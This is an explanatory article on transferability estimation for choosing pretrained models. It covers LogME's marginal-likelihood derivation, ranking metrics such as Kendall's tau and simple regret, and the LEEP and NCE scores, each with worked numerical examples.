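# Choosing a pretrained model without training it: how LogME, ModelGPT and similar scores work and where they fail

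## The selection problem and how a selection score is judged

Transferability estimation is the task of predicting which of many pretrained models will work best on a new dataset, without training each one on that dataset. Pretrained models are neural networks already trained on a large general collection, such as the labelled photographs of ImageNet, that other people reuse for narrower jobs, such as telling aircraft types apart or grading retina scans. The set of candidate models is called the model zoo, and the new dataset is called the target dataset. A selection method gives each model in the zoo a number, called the transferability score, and the user picks the model with the highest score.

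*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) traces the field to two scores from 2019. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a score that works for many more kinds of model, and the score has become a standard point of comparison. *LOVM* (Zohar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) then posed the problem of choosing a model from a written description of the task, without any target images.

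### The cost of trying every model

The obvious way to choose is to fine-tune every candidate (train it further on the target dataset) and keep the one with the best test accuracy. This takes many training runs per model, because the result depends heavily on the learning rate (how far each training step moves the network's weights) and the weight decay (how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero). A good model with bad settings can score lower than a mediocre one with good settings. You et al. therefore tried seven values of each setting, or 49 combinations per model. Singh et al. used a smaller four-by-five grid, which still requires 20 runs for every model on every dataset.

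Kaichao You and colleagues found that the whole fine-tuning procedure took 161,000 seconds, or about 45 hours, for the image network ResNet-50 on a dataset of aircraft photographs. At that pace, ten candidates would take more than eighteen days. Computing their score took 50 seconds, including 37 to run the images through the network once. The speedup is smaller when that single pass is slow. For a language model on a text task, fine-tuning took 100,200 seconds and the score took 1,157, so the score was 86 times faster, compared with more than 3,000 times for the image network.

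Users would not need to select a model for each task if one model were best at everything. You et al. give a small counterexample, comparing three versions of MoCo, an image network trained without labels, on two tasks. The version that did best on aircraft photographs came second at predicting the size, orientation and position of simple drawn shapes.

Model zoos have also grown. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a popular site for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models in 2025, and its *Models* page now lists about 3.2 million. At that scale even fast scores require a lot of computation, as Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ModelLens*, because most need at least one pass over the target data per candidate. Cai and colleagues gathered performance records for 47,000 models; at 50 seconds each, scoring all of them on one dataset would take about 27 days. Their method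 predicts rankings from public leaderboard records and model descriptions, without running any candidate. Scores like LogME suit a shortlist, and researchers have tested them on shortlists, with ten ImageNet models in the main LogME experiment and 35 models in the LOVM benchmark.

### Features, fine-tuning and zero-shot classification

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns an image into a feature (also called an embedding), a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and the head uses that list to predict the image's class. To adapt the network to a new task, an engineer usually replaces the head with a new one that has an output for each new class, then trains on labelled images from the new task. Fine-tuning changes the feature extractor as well as the head.

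Vision-language models (VLMs) such as CLIP offer a way to classify images with no further training. A VLM has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both produce features in the same space, so that one can compare an image with a sentence directly. To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each class, typically "A photo of" plus the class name, and runs these texts through the text encoder. Call the resulting features *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and call the image's feature *x*. The predicted class is the one whose text feature has the highest cosine similarity with *x*:

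$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j} \; \frac{x \cdot t_j}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert t_j \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. If an image has the feature (0.6, 0.8), the text for "cat" has (1, 0) and the text for "dog" has (0, 1), the similarities are 0.6 and 0.8. Zero-shot classification predicts the class with the highest similarity, which here is "dog".

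Zero-shot classification requires no training, but finding the most accurate VLM for a task still requires testing. Someone has to collect and label images from that task, then run every candidate on them. Zohar and colleagues did this for 35 VLMs on 23 datasets, 805 evaluations in all, to establish the true rankings for their benchmark. They observe that many users lack the means to do the same for their own tasks.

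A good general record doesn't settle the choice either. In *Bridge the Modality and Capability Gaps in Vision-Language Model Selection*, Yi, He and colleagues (2024) ranked 43 VLMs on each of the 23 datasets and found that a model's best and worst ranks were 38.86 places apart on average. This average uses only the two extremes for each model, so one unusual dataset can inflate it, but it does show that hardly any model ranks near the top on every dataset.

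### What each score takes as input

The word "best" thus has two meanings in this literature. LogME and its relatives are meant to predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning. ModelGPT (the usual name for the method in the LOVM paper) and its successor SWAB, from Yi and colleagues, are meant to predict zero-shot accuracy. The methods also differ in how much information about the target task they need. Several use reference datasets, which are other labelled datasets on which the candidates' accuracies are already known.

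| Score | Target images | Labels for them | Other inputs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | yes | yes | none | performance after fine-tuning |
| Unlabelled-image scores | yes | no | in several methods, reference datasets | accuracy on the target dataset |
| ModelGPT | no | no | class names, a task description, accuracies on reference datasets | zero-shot accuracy |
| SWAB | no | no | class names, a task description, labelled images and accuracies from reference datasets | zero-shot ranking |

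In the middle category, Zohar and colleagues list methods that measure how often several classifiers agree on the same unlabelled images, and others that estimate accuracy from statistics of the features. DCD, a recent method in this category, works with VLMs. According to Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, it uses unlabelled images from the target and reference datasets to judge which reference datasets resemble the target.

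LogME needs labels for the target images, but it does not train any candidate model. It runs the images through each candidate once to extract features, then uses linear algebra to compute the probability of the labels given those features.

LogME's need for target labels is easy to miss for two reasons. First, *Which Model to Transfer?*, a survey by Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024), calls LogME "source-free". "Source" there means the dataset the candidate was pretrained on, so a source-free score can still need target labels. Second, Yi and colleagues describe running LogME on captions written by a language model instead of on images. No one has to label an image in that case, but LogME still uses labels, because the language model writes each caption for a given class.

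ModelGPT and SWAB use no labels for the target images, but they fit a small ranking model to results on the reference datasets. Kwon and colleagues therefore reserve "training-free" for methods that fit nothing. Here the term means that no candidate model is trained, so it covers all the ModelGPT, SWAB and LogME scores in the table.

### Measures of a good ranking

To test a selection score, researchers take a zoo and a dataset for which they have already paid the full cost, so that they know the true performance of every model, and compare the ranking by score with the true ranking. The commonest measure of agreement is Kendall's τ. Take every possible pair of models. A pair is concordant if the model with the higher score also has the higher true performance, and discordant if it has the lower. With *M* models there are *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, and

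$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{M(M-1)/2}$$

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means exactly reversed rankings, and a score unrelated to performance gives values around 0. You et al. prefer τ to other correlations because it is easy to interpret. The share of pairs the score orders correctly is (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.5 means 75% of pairs are in the right order.

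Only the direction of each difference matters, so a pair of models that differ by 0.2 percentage points counts as much as a pair that differ by 20. But Singh and colleagues note that a gap of 0.2 points can come from chance variation in fine-tuning.

Plain τ also gives disagreements at the bottom of the list as much weight as those at the top. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, showed how misleading this can be by ranking the roughly four million pages of English Wikipedia by two measures of importance, the number of incoming links and Google's PageRank. The two rankings had almost the same top twenty pages, yet τ between them was only 0.75. They disagreed mostly on obscure pages, and among pages with only one or two incoming links, τ was 0.31.

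Vigna's remedy was to give each pair a weight that depends on the ranks of its two members, counted from 0 at the top. In the standard version, which is also the default in the Python library SciPy, a pair with ranks *r* and *s* has the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{r+1} + \frac{1}{s+1}$$

Weighted τ is the total weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight of all pairs. SciPy does this calculation twice, taking the ranks first from one list and then from the other, and averages the results. Singh and colleagues print a formula that divides by the number of pairs instead, which would give even a perfect ranking of their eleven models a score of only about 0.55. They report values up to 0.99, so their computation must have used the correct version. You and colleagues also apply the "share of pairs" interpretation to weighted τ, which is slightly loose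 because weighted τ measures a share of the weight.

Papers on language-only selection, where the user has text but no target images, mainly report top-5 recall, the share of the five truly best models that the method also places in its own top five. Picking five models at random from a zoo of 43 would give a recall of about 0.12 on average. These papers also report τ, but theirs is a different measure that covers only the top five. Kwon and colleagues explain that the released code computes τ over the models that appear in both top fives and returns 0 if there are fewer than three.

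With exactly three shared models, τ can only be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. A method that finds two of the five best models and ranks them correctly gets 0, the same as one that finds none. The better methods in the LOVM paper have an average recall of about one half, or two to three models out of five, so finding only two is not rare. A τ from a language-only paper and a weighted τ from a LogME paper are therefore not comparable, even when the numbers are similar.

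Simple regret, unlike these measures, shows how much accuracy the user loses by following the score. It is the accuracy of the best candidate minus the accuracy of the model that the method ranks first, so 0 means that the method chose the best model available. Kwon and colleagues argue for it because people deploy one model, not a ranked list. Each dataset contributes only one choice, so a lucky pick can change the result considerably, and a stable estimate requires averaging over many datasets (Kwon and colleagues used 22). The same regret can also differ in importance, since five points is a serious loss when the candidates' accuracies span ten points but a minor one when they span sixty.

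### A worked example

Suppose a model zoo has five models, A to E, whose true accuracies on the target dataset are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent. One score ranks them B, A, C, D, E, and another ranks them A, E, D, C, B.

The five models form ten pairs. The order B A C D E gets only one of them wrong, A against B, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The order A E D C B gets the four pairs that involve A right and the other six wrong, so τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. The score that gives the first order has the higher τ, but it picks B, with an accuracy of 80, while the other score picks A, with an accuracy of 90.

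| Predicted order | Kendall's τ | Weighted τ | Model chosen | Simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A C D E | 0.8 | 0.67 | B | 10 points |
| A E D C B | −0.2 | 0.16 | A | 0 points |

Weighting the pairs narrows the gap between the two orders but does not reverse it. B A C D E gets only the heaviest of the ten pairs wrong, which has a weight of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 out of a total of 9.13, and its score falls to 0.67. A E D C B gets the four pairs that involve A right, and these carry 58% of the total weight, so its score rises above zero. Top-5 recall is 1 for every order of five models, so it cannot separate the two. Kwon and colleagues found the same disagreement among real language-only methods, where the method with the better ranking score often chose the worse model.

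τ is still useful because it reflects the order of the models below first place, which regret at the first place ignores. That order matters if, for example, A is too large for the user's hardware. The order B A C D E then leads to B, the best remaining model, while A E D C B leads to E, the worst, which is 30 points lower.

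## LogME: how well frozen features explain the labels

LogME, short for "logarithm of maximum evidence", measures how probable the target labels are if a simple linear rule produces them from a pretrained model's features. The model stays frozen, meaning its weights don't change. LogME needs only a feature vector and a label for each example, so researchers have also applied it to language models, on the GLUE collection of text tasks, and to the features of captions.

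### From features to a score

The calculation starts with *n* labelled images from the target dataset. One pass through the network turns each image into a feature of *D* numbers. These features form the rows of an *n* × *D* matrix *F*. Suppose for now that each label is a single number, so the labels form a column *y* of length *n*.

You and colleagues then assume a linear model, because engineers usually put a linear layer on top of a pretrained network. Each label is a weighted sum of the image's features plus random noise:

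$$y_i = w^T f_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \beta^{-1})$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the feature of image *i*, *w* is a vector of *D* weights, and β is the precision of the noise (one divided by its variance). A large β means the labels lie close to the weighted sum. Before any labels are seen, each weight has a Gaussian distribution, called the prior, centred on zero with precision α. A large α means the weights are probably small.

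The obvious way to score a model would be to find the single best *w* and record how well it fits. LogME instead averages the fit over every possible *w*, in proportion to the prior. This average is the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood:

$$p(y \mid F, \alpha, \beta) = \int p(w \mid \alpha)\, p(y \mid F, w, \beta)\, dw = \left(\frac{\beta}{2\pi}\right)^{\frac{n}{2}} \left(\frac{\alpha}{2\pi}\right)^{\frac{D}{2}} \int e^{-\frac{\alpha}{2} w^T w - \frac{\beta}{2} \lVert Fw - y \rVert^2}\, dw$$

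An integral over a thousand weights looks hopeless, but this one has an exact answer. The exponent is quadratic in *w*, so completing the square turns it into a Gaussian curve around a best value *m*, plus terms that do not depend on *w*:

$$-\frac{1}{2}(w-m)^T A\,(w-m) - \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert Fm - y\rVert^2 - \frac{\alpha}{2} m^T m, \qquad A = \alpha I + \beta F^T F, \quad m = \beta A^{-1} F^T y$$

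The Gaussian part integrates to (2π)^(D/2) divided by the square root of the determinant of *A*. Taking the logarithm of the whole expression gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha, \beta) = \frac{1}{2}\Big( n\log\beta + D\log\alpha - n\log 2\pi - \beta\,\lVert Fm-y\rVert^2 - \alpha\, m^Tm - \log|A| \Big)$$

The values of α and β are still open. LogME uses the pair that makes the evidence largest, which is the "maximum" in its name. No formula gives that pair directly, so the algorithm starts from α = β = 1 and alternates between two steps, a procedure that David MacKay published in 1992. It computes *A*, *m* and a quantity γ from the current α and β, then updates both:

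$$\gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\beta\sigma_i^2}{\alpha + \beta\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \alpha \leftarrow \frac{\gamma}{m^T m}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \frac{n - \gamma}{\lVert Fm - y\rVert^2}$$

The numbers σᵢ² are the eigenvalues of *F*ᵀ*F*, which measure how far the features spread along each of *D* perpendicular directions. Each term of γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 where the data, rather than the prior, determine the weight. So γ is roughly the number of weights that the data determine. The new 1/α is the average squared size of those weights, and the new 1/β is the average squared error after allowing for the γ weights used in fitting. Kaichao You and colleagues found that three rounds or fewer were enough in practice.

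The log evidence grows in proportion to the number of images, *n*, so the final LogME score is the log evidence divided by *n*.

Class labels are not numbers on a scale, and with a proper probability model for classes the integral has no exact solution. LogME therefore turns *K* classes into *K* columns of zeros and ones (one-hot labels). The "cat" column has a 1 for every cat image and a 0 for every other image. LogME runs a separate regression on each column, with its own α and β, and averages the *K* results. *Ranking and Tuning Pre-trained Models* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a longer journal version, also tried a proper class model, using the Laplace approximation for the integral. On aircraft photographs, the class model's scores had a weighted τ of −0.32 with fine-tuned accuracy, compared with 0.59 for the regression method.

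### A worked example

Suppose four images have labels 1, 1, −1 and −1, and two pretrained models each produce one feature per image. To keep the arithmetic short, the two classes share one column of labels instead of having a column each. Model A gives the features 2, 1, −1, −2. Model B gives 2, 1, 1, −2, so the second and third images have the same feature but different labels.

With one feature, *F*ᵀ*F* is the sum of the squared features, which is 10 for both models. *F*ᵀ*y* is 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 for model A and 2 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 4 for model B. The update rules then settle at these values:

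| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 2, 1, 1, −2 |
| α | 2.885 | 12.5 |
| β | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| *A* = α + 10β | 77.88 | 25 |
| Best weight *m* | 0.578 | 0.2 |
| Squared error at *m* | 0.405 | 2.8 |
| Log evidence | −3.294 | −5.576 |
| LogME (divided by 4) | −0.823 | −1.394 |

One more round confirms that model A has converged. γ is 75/77.88 = 0.963, so the new α is 0.963/0.578² = 2.885 and the new β is (4 − 0.963)/0.405 = 7.5, the values that went in. Putting them into the formula for the log evidence, with each term halved, gives

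$$4.030 + 0.530 - 3.676 - 1.519 - 0.481 - 2.178 = -3.294$$

and for model B

$$0.446 + 1.263 - 3.676 - 1.750 - 0.250 - 1.609 = -5.576$$

Model A scores higher, as it should. The gap of 2.28 in log evidence means the four labels are about ten times as probable under model A as under model B.

Starting from α = β = 1, model A reaches α = 2.90 and β = 7.49 after two rounds. Model B is slower and has reached α = 10.9 after three rounds, but its score already matches its final value of −1.394 to three decimals because the evidence is nearly flat around its maximum.

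For a feature with no linear relation to the labels, such as 1, 2, 1, 2, the best weight is zero, α grows without limit, and the score is −1.419. Model B scores only slightly higher.

### Why evidence overfits less

A model with enough features can fit any labels perfectly. A third model could give each of the four images its own feature, equal to 1 for that image and 0 for the other three. Setting each weight equal to the corresponding label then reproduces all four labels. A score based on the best fit would rank this model first, although it has learned nothing that could help with a fifth image. Its LogME is −1.419, the same as for the useless feature.

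The reason is that evidence averages over all weights. The private features can match any pattern of labels equally well, so the model spreads its probability over all of them and each pattern gets little. In *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection*, Knuth, Habeck and colleagues (2014) write the evidence as the best achievable fit multiplied by a penalty called the Occam factor. For a model with one adjustable weight, this factor is roughly the range of weights that is still plausible after seeing the data, divided by the range that was plausible before.

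In the worked example, the log evidence is the sum of the fit at *m* and the penalty. For model A, the labels narrow the spread of the weight from 0.59 to 0.11, the fit is −1.164 and the penalty is −2.129. For model B, the spread narrows only from 0.28 to 0.20, so the penalty is just −0.597, but the fit is far worse at −4.979. Model A therefore has the higher log evidence despite its larger penalty.

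Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) describe the evidence another way in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. It is the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the last. Features score high if earlier labels help predict later ones. The private features score low because one image's label gives no information about another's.

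Maximising the evidence can still overfit. Lotfi and colleagues deliberately overfitted it by letting a small neural network set the centre of the prior and training it to raise the evidence, which led to confident, wrong predictions away from the training points. LogME is much less exposed to this because it tunes only two numbers per class. You and colleagues overstate the case in the abstract of the 2021 paper, where they call maximum evidence "immune to over-fitting". Later in the paper they say only that it is "less prone" to it.

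Their other objection, which applies more directly, is that evidence measures how probable the labels were under the prior, while a user wants to know how well the model will predict after learning from them. The early terms of the product, where the model has seen almost no labels, count as much as the late ones. Features whose predictions start badly but improve quickly can therefore score lower than features that start well and end up worse. Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early terms, which LogME keeps, and found that the remaining terms track performance on new data better.

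Kaichao You and colleagues compared LogME with the accuracy of a linear layer trained on the frozen features, using 12 models and Caltech, a dataset of everyday objects. LogME agreed with fine-tuned accuracy much better than the layer's accuracy did, even after they tuned how strongly the layer's training penalised large weights. Trying more settings for this penalty sometimes made the layer's agreement worse. Computing LogME also took a third of the time needed to train the layer once. The comparison covers only one dataset, so it is weak evidence that LogME is better in general.

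### Making the calculation fast

The update rules are slow if computed as written. Each round inverts *A*, a *D* × *D* matrix, and multiplies the inverse by the whole feature matrix, and the algorithm repeats this for every class. With 1,000 features, 10,000 images and 1,000 classes, the total is on the order of 10¹³ operations. You et al. put the running time at about that of fine-tuning, which would defeat the purpose.

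Their solution is to decompose *F*ᵀ*F* once, at the start, into *V* diag(σ²) *V*ᵀ, where the columns of *V* are the perpendicular directions mentioned above. Adding α to every diagonal entry and multiplying by β does not change these directions, so for any α and β

$$A^{-1} = V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha + \beta\sigma_i^2}\right)V^T$$

Inverting the matrix now means dividing by *D* numbers. The algorithm reuses the same decomposition for every round and every class, since the features do not depend on the labels. It also computes *m* from right to left, starting with *F*ᵀ*y*, so each step only multiplies a matrix by a single column. For the sizes above, the count drops to about 2 × 10¹⁰.

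The 2022 version removes the large matrices from the loop altogether. You and colleagues noticed that the updates depend on α and β only through their ratio *t* = α/β, so the search has one unknown instead of two. They decompose *F* itself and keep only its *r* directions with nonzero spread. Let *z*ᵢ be the component of the label column along direction *i*, and let Δ be the squared length of whatever part of the labels no linear rule on the features can reach. Everything the updates need is then a short sum:

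$$\gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{t+\sigma_i^2}, \qquad m^Tm = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_i^2 z_i^2}{(t+\sigma_i^2)^2}, \qquad \lVert Fm-y\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{z_i^2}{(1+\sigma_i^2/t)^2} + \Delta$$

In the worked example, *r* is 1 and the labels have a total squared length of 4. Model A's feature accounts for *z*² = 3.6 of that, leaving Δ = 0.4. Model B's feature accounts for 1.6, leaving 2.4.

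The new form also let them prove when the procedure converges, which MacKay had not done. It converges if *r* is smaller than the number of images and, broadly, the labels line up more with the directions in which the features vary widely than with those in which they barely vary. With one feature and the four labels above, the condition becomes *z*² > 1. Both models satisfy it, as did every case in the paper's experiments.

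They also proved that copying all the features several times, or padding them with zeros, doesn't change the LogME score. So a network with 2,048 features doesn't score higher than one with 1,024 just because it has more features.

The measured times are again for ResNet-50 on the aircraft photographs:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a search over settings | 161,000 s |
| Extracting the features | 37 s |
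| Maximising the evidence, literal version | 802.5 s |
| Maximising the evidence, 2021 version | 13.1 s |
| Maximising the evidence, 2022 version | 6.1 s |

With feature extraction included, the 2022 version of LogME takes 43 seconds, seven fewer than the 2021 version. Better algebra could save little more time, since running the images through the network takes 37 of those seconds. Much of LogME's advantage over fine-tuning comes from skipping the search over 49 combinations of settings. A single fine-tuning run takes about 3,300 seconds, roughly 66 times as long as the 2021 version. LogME also cuts memory use from 6.3 GB to 53 MB.

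### The 2021 tests

For the main experiment, You and colleagues fine-tuned ten ImageNet-pretrained models on each of nine image datasets to establish the true rankings. All ten were convolutional networks, the standard type of image network at the time, and dated from 2019 or earlier. In 2022 the group repeated the test with two more models, ResNet-34 and Wide ResNet-50. The table gives the weighted τ between LogME and fine-tuned accuracy for both rounds. The last two columns give simple regret, which the paper does not report, calculated from the 2021 accuracies.

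| Dataset | Weighted τ, 10 models (2021) | Weighted τ, 12 models (2022) | Model with highest LogME (2021) | Simple regret (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.54 | 0.59 | Inception v3 | 0 |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 0.67 | 0.66 | Inception v3 | 0 |
| Caltech (objects) | 0.70 | 0.66 | Inception v3 | 0 |
| Cars | 0.65 | 0.69 | ResNet-152 | 0.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.78 | 0.82 | ResNet-152 | 0 |
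| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.79 | 0.77 | ResNet-152 | 0 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.48 | 0.50 | ResNet-152 | 1.8 points |
| Pets | 0.58 | 0.61 | Inception v3 | 1.0 points |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.86 | 0.71 | ResNet-152 | 0 |

The average weighted τ is 0.67 in both rounds. Kaichao You and colleagues wrote that most tasks reach 0.7 or 0.8, but only four of the nine values in 2021 are 0.70 or more. LogME's choices look better than its rankings. It picked the best of the ten models on six datasets, and its choices were on average 0.34 points below the best model, although always choosing Inception v3 would have reduced that gap to 0.30.

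The 2021 paper also compares LogME with two earlier scores, NCE (2019) and LEEP (2020). Both use a model's predictions of which pretraining classes, such as ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the target images belong to. LogME had a higher weighted τ than LEEP on eight of nine datasets and a higher one than NCE on seven. On the textures, which have little in common with ImageNet's objects, the weighted τ of both older scores was negative. These comparisons are unreliable because You and colleagues later stated, on the page where they publish their code, that the LEEP and NCE figures came from "historical code with bugs". The 2022 paper has the same LEEP and NCE scores for the ten models that appear in both papers, so the problem affects both.

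The code page also gives a sample ranking for the aircraft photographs, which differs from the published one only in Inception v3's score. Inception v3 scores 0.940 on the code page and comes eighth of eleven, while in the paper it scores 0.953 and comes first. It is the most accurate model on this dataset, at 88.8%. With the lower score, LogME would pick ResNet-152, at 85.3%, and the regret would be 3.5 points instead of zero. Whatever the cause, the difference of 0.013 is two thirds of the range between the best and worst scores of the other ten models.

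LogME can also handle tasks that require predicting a number, which LEEP and NCE cannot. Kaichao You and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. The weighted τ between LogME and the fine-tuned models' accuracy, measured by squared error, was 0.84 for the ten ImageNet models in 2021 and 0.79 for twelve in 2022.

The last vision test used four self-supervised models (trained without labels): SimCLR and the three versions of MoCo. Fine-tuning SimCLR failed on dSprites, so that task had only three models.

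| Model | LogME on aircraft | Accuracy on aircraft | LogME on dSprites | Squared error on dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.950 | 88.1% | – | – |
| MoCo 800 | 0.946 | 87.0% | 1.58 | 0.050 |
| MoCo V2 | 0.941 | 84.2% | 1.64 | 0.047 |
| MoCo V1 | 0.934 | 81.7% | 1.52 | 0.069 |

LogME ranked the models correctly on both tasks, for a weighted τ of 1. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking would be correct one time in 24 with four models and one time in six with three.

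LogME does worse when the two dSprites experiments are combined. All three MoCo models had larger errors after fine-tuning than any of the ten ImageNet models, whose errors ran from 0.028 to 0.045. Yet MoCo V2's LogME score of 1.64 ties with the best of the ten, ResNet-101. LogME correctly orders only five of the 30 possible pairs of a MoCo model and an ImageNet model. The score worked within each family of models but failed between them, which matters because a real model zoo usually contains both.

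### What the number measures, and what it leaves out

LogME measures how well a linear rule on the features predicts the labels *before* fine-tuning. Kaichao You and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion and leave the features after fine-tuning to future work. Some networks improve much more than others when fine-tuning changes their features. On the aircraft photographs, the small network NASNet-A Mobile reached only 72.8% after fine-tuning, ten points below the next-worst model. But its LogME of 0.948 tied for third place among the ten models and was higher than that of ResNet-50, which reached 86.6%. Its frozen features suited the task about as well as those of models that ended up much more accurate, but fine-tuning improved them less.

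LogME can also underrate a model. In a test on finding names in text, the language model RoBERTa tied for the best result after fine-tuning, but LogME ranked it sixth of eight. Kaichao You and colleagues suspect that its long pretraining had fitted its features closely to the pretraining task while leaving the network easy to retrain. Later methods try to estimate how fine-tuning changes the network. *LEAD* (2025), for example, uses a differential equation to describe how a network's outputs change during fine-tuning and solves it for the final state.

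The LogME formula also leaves out the fine-tuning recipe. A model gets the same score on a given dataset whether the engineer trains it for an hour or a week, at a good learning rate or a poor one. You et al. argue that a better recipe usually improves all models without changing their ranking. They cite their own earlier study, in which the models that did better with ordinary fine-tuning mostly also did better with a more elaborate method, across three datasets and four sample sizes. Even if that holds, the score doesn't help with choosing the recipe, so the user still has to search for good settings for the chosen model.

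LogME does not estimate accuracy, partly because its regression penalises any distance from the label, even on the correct side of the decision boundary. Suppose a model gives the four images in the worked example the features 20, 1, −1 and −1. A cut at zero sorts all four correctly, while no cut can do so for model B, which gives the second and third images the same feature. But the extreme value of 20 prevents a good linear fit, so the model scores −1.412, below model B's −1.394.

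Another reason is that the score depends heavily on the number of classes. With *K* classes of equal size, each column of one-hot labels is almost all zeros when *K* is large, and a rule that always predicts zero is nearly right. Features that carry no information then get a LogME of

$$-\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{2\pi}{K} - \frac{1}{2}$$

which is −0.27 for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, 0.88 for the 100 classes of the aircraft photographs and 1.57 for the 397 classes of SUN. The ten models scored between 0.29 and 0.47 on CIFAR-10, where they reached about 97% accuracy, and between 1.70 and 1.76 on SUN, where they reached about 63%. So a LogME of 1.7 is not better than one of 0.4 unless both come from the same dataset. *ETran* (2023) includes a direct test, which fixed the model and used the scores to rank target datasets by how well the model would do on them. Over 11 models, LogME's average weighted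 τ was −0.020, no better than chance.

Differences in LogME between models on one dataset are also hard to interpret. In 2022, Kaichao You and colleagues scored three models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, with the standard version as the target dataset. LogME ranked them correctly, but it rose by 0.010 when accuracy rose from 76.6% to 84.5%, and by 0.049 when accuracy rose only from 84.5% to 85.3%.

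Finally, the score depends on which labelled images the user happens to have. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, found that LogME ranked the same pretrained model first on four random samples of about 27 breast-ultrasound images and last on a fifth.

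## Other scores that use labelled target images

Like LogME, most alternatives score models without training them. They need labelled target images, which they pass once through each frozen network. NCE and LEEP use the model's original output classes, while most later scores use only its features.

### Old classes as predictors of new ones

A network pretrained on ImageNet still has its old head, which gives every image a probability for each of 1,000 categories. Few target images belong to any of these categories, but the old head's predictions can still help distinguish the target classes, for example if it labels nearly every truck as a car and nearly every wolf as a dog.

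NCE, short for negative conditional entropy, measures how much uncertainty about the new label *y* remains once the old label *z* is known. Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, compute it by counting how often each pair of labels occurs together:

$$\text{NCE} = -H(Y \mid Z) = \sum_{y,z} \hat{P}(y,z)\,\log\frac{\hat{P}(y,z)}{\hat{P}(z)}$$

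NCE is 0 if each old label occurs with only one new label, and −log 2 = −0.693 if each old label splits evenly between two new ones. A model's average log-likelihood is the mean logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. Tran and colleagues proved that a new head on the frozen features can reach an average log-likelihood of at least NCE plus the old model's average log-likelihood on the old task. Their proof assumes that both tasks label the same images, as when each face photograph is labelled with both who the person is and whether they are smiling. A new dataset has no old labels, so later work uses the label that the old head rates most probable for each image.

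Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, kept all the old head's probabilities instead of only the top guess. Let θ(*x*)_z be the probability that the old head gives to old class *z* for image *x*. LEEP adds up these probabilities over the images of each new class and turns the sums into a table of how likely each new label is given each old one:

$$\hat{P}(y \mid z) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y}\theta(x_i)_z}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta(x_i)_z}$$

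The table and the old head together make a simple classifier, the expected empirical predictor. It draws an old class from the head's probabilities, then draws a new class from the table. LEEP is the average log-likelihood of this classifier on the target images:

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{z}\hat{P}(y_i \mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z$$

Suppose the old classes are "car" and "dog", the new classes are "truck" and "wolf", and there are four target images. The last column, explained below, is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct new label.

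| Image | Old head: car | Old head: dog | Probability of the correct new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Truck 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Wolf 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Wolf 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The "car" column adds up to 2.0, of which the trucks contribute 1.6, so the probability of "truck" given "car" is 0.8. The other entries follow in the same way:

| | Given car | Given dog |
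|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wolf | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For the first truck, the predictor gives "truck" a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Averaging the logarithms of the four probabilities gives a LEEP of −0.388. An old head that gave the same output for every image would score −0.693.

In the same example, a table that always turned "car" into "truck" and "dog" into "wolf" would have an average log-likelihood of −0.227, which is better than that of LEEP's own table. *PACTran* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes the general objection that the counted table does not maximise the likelihood that LEEP reports. It adds that LEEP builds and tests the table on the same images, so LEEP behaves more like a training error than an error on new data.

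Nguyen and colleagues state that LEEP is never lower than NCE plus the average log-probability of the old head's top guesses. In the example, the top guesses separate trucks from wolves perfectly, so NCE is 0 and the bound is −0.227, but LEEP is lower, at −0.388. The bound requires both scores to use the same table, but NCE's table counts top guesses while LEEP's adds up probabilities.

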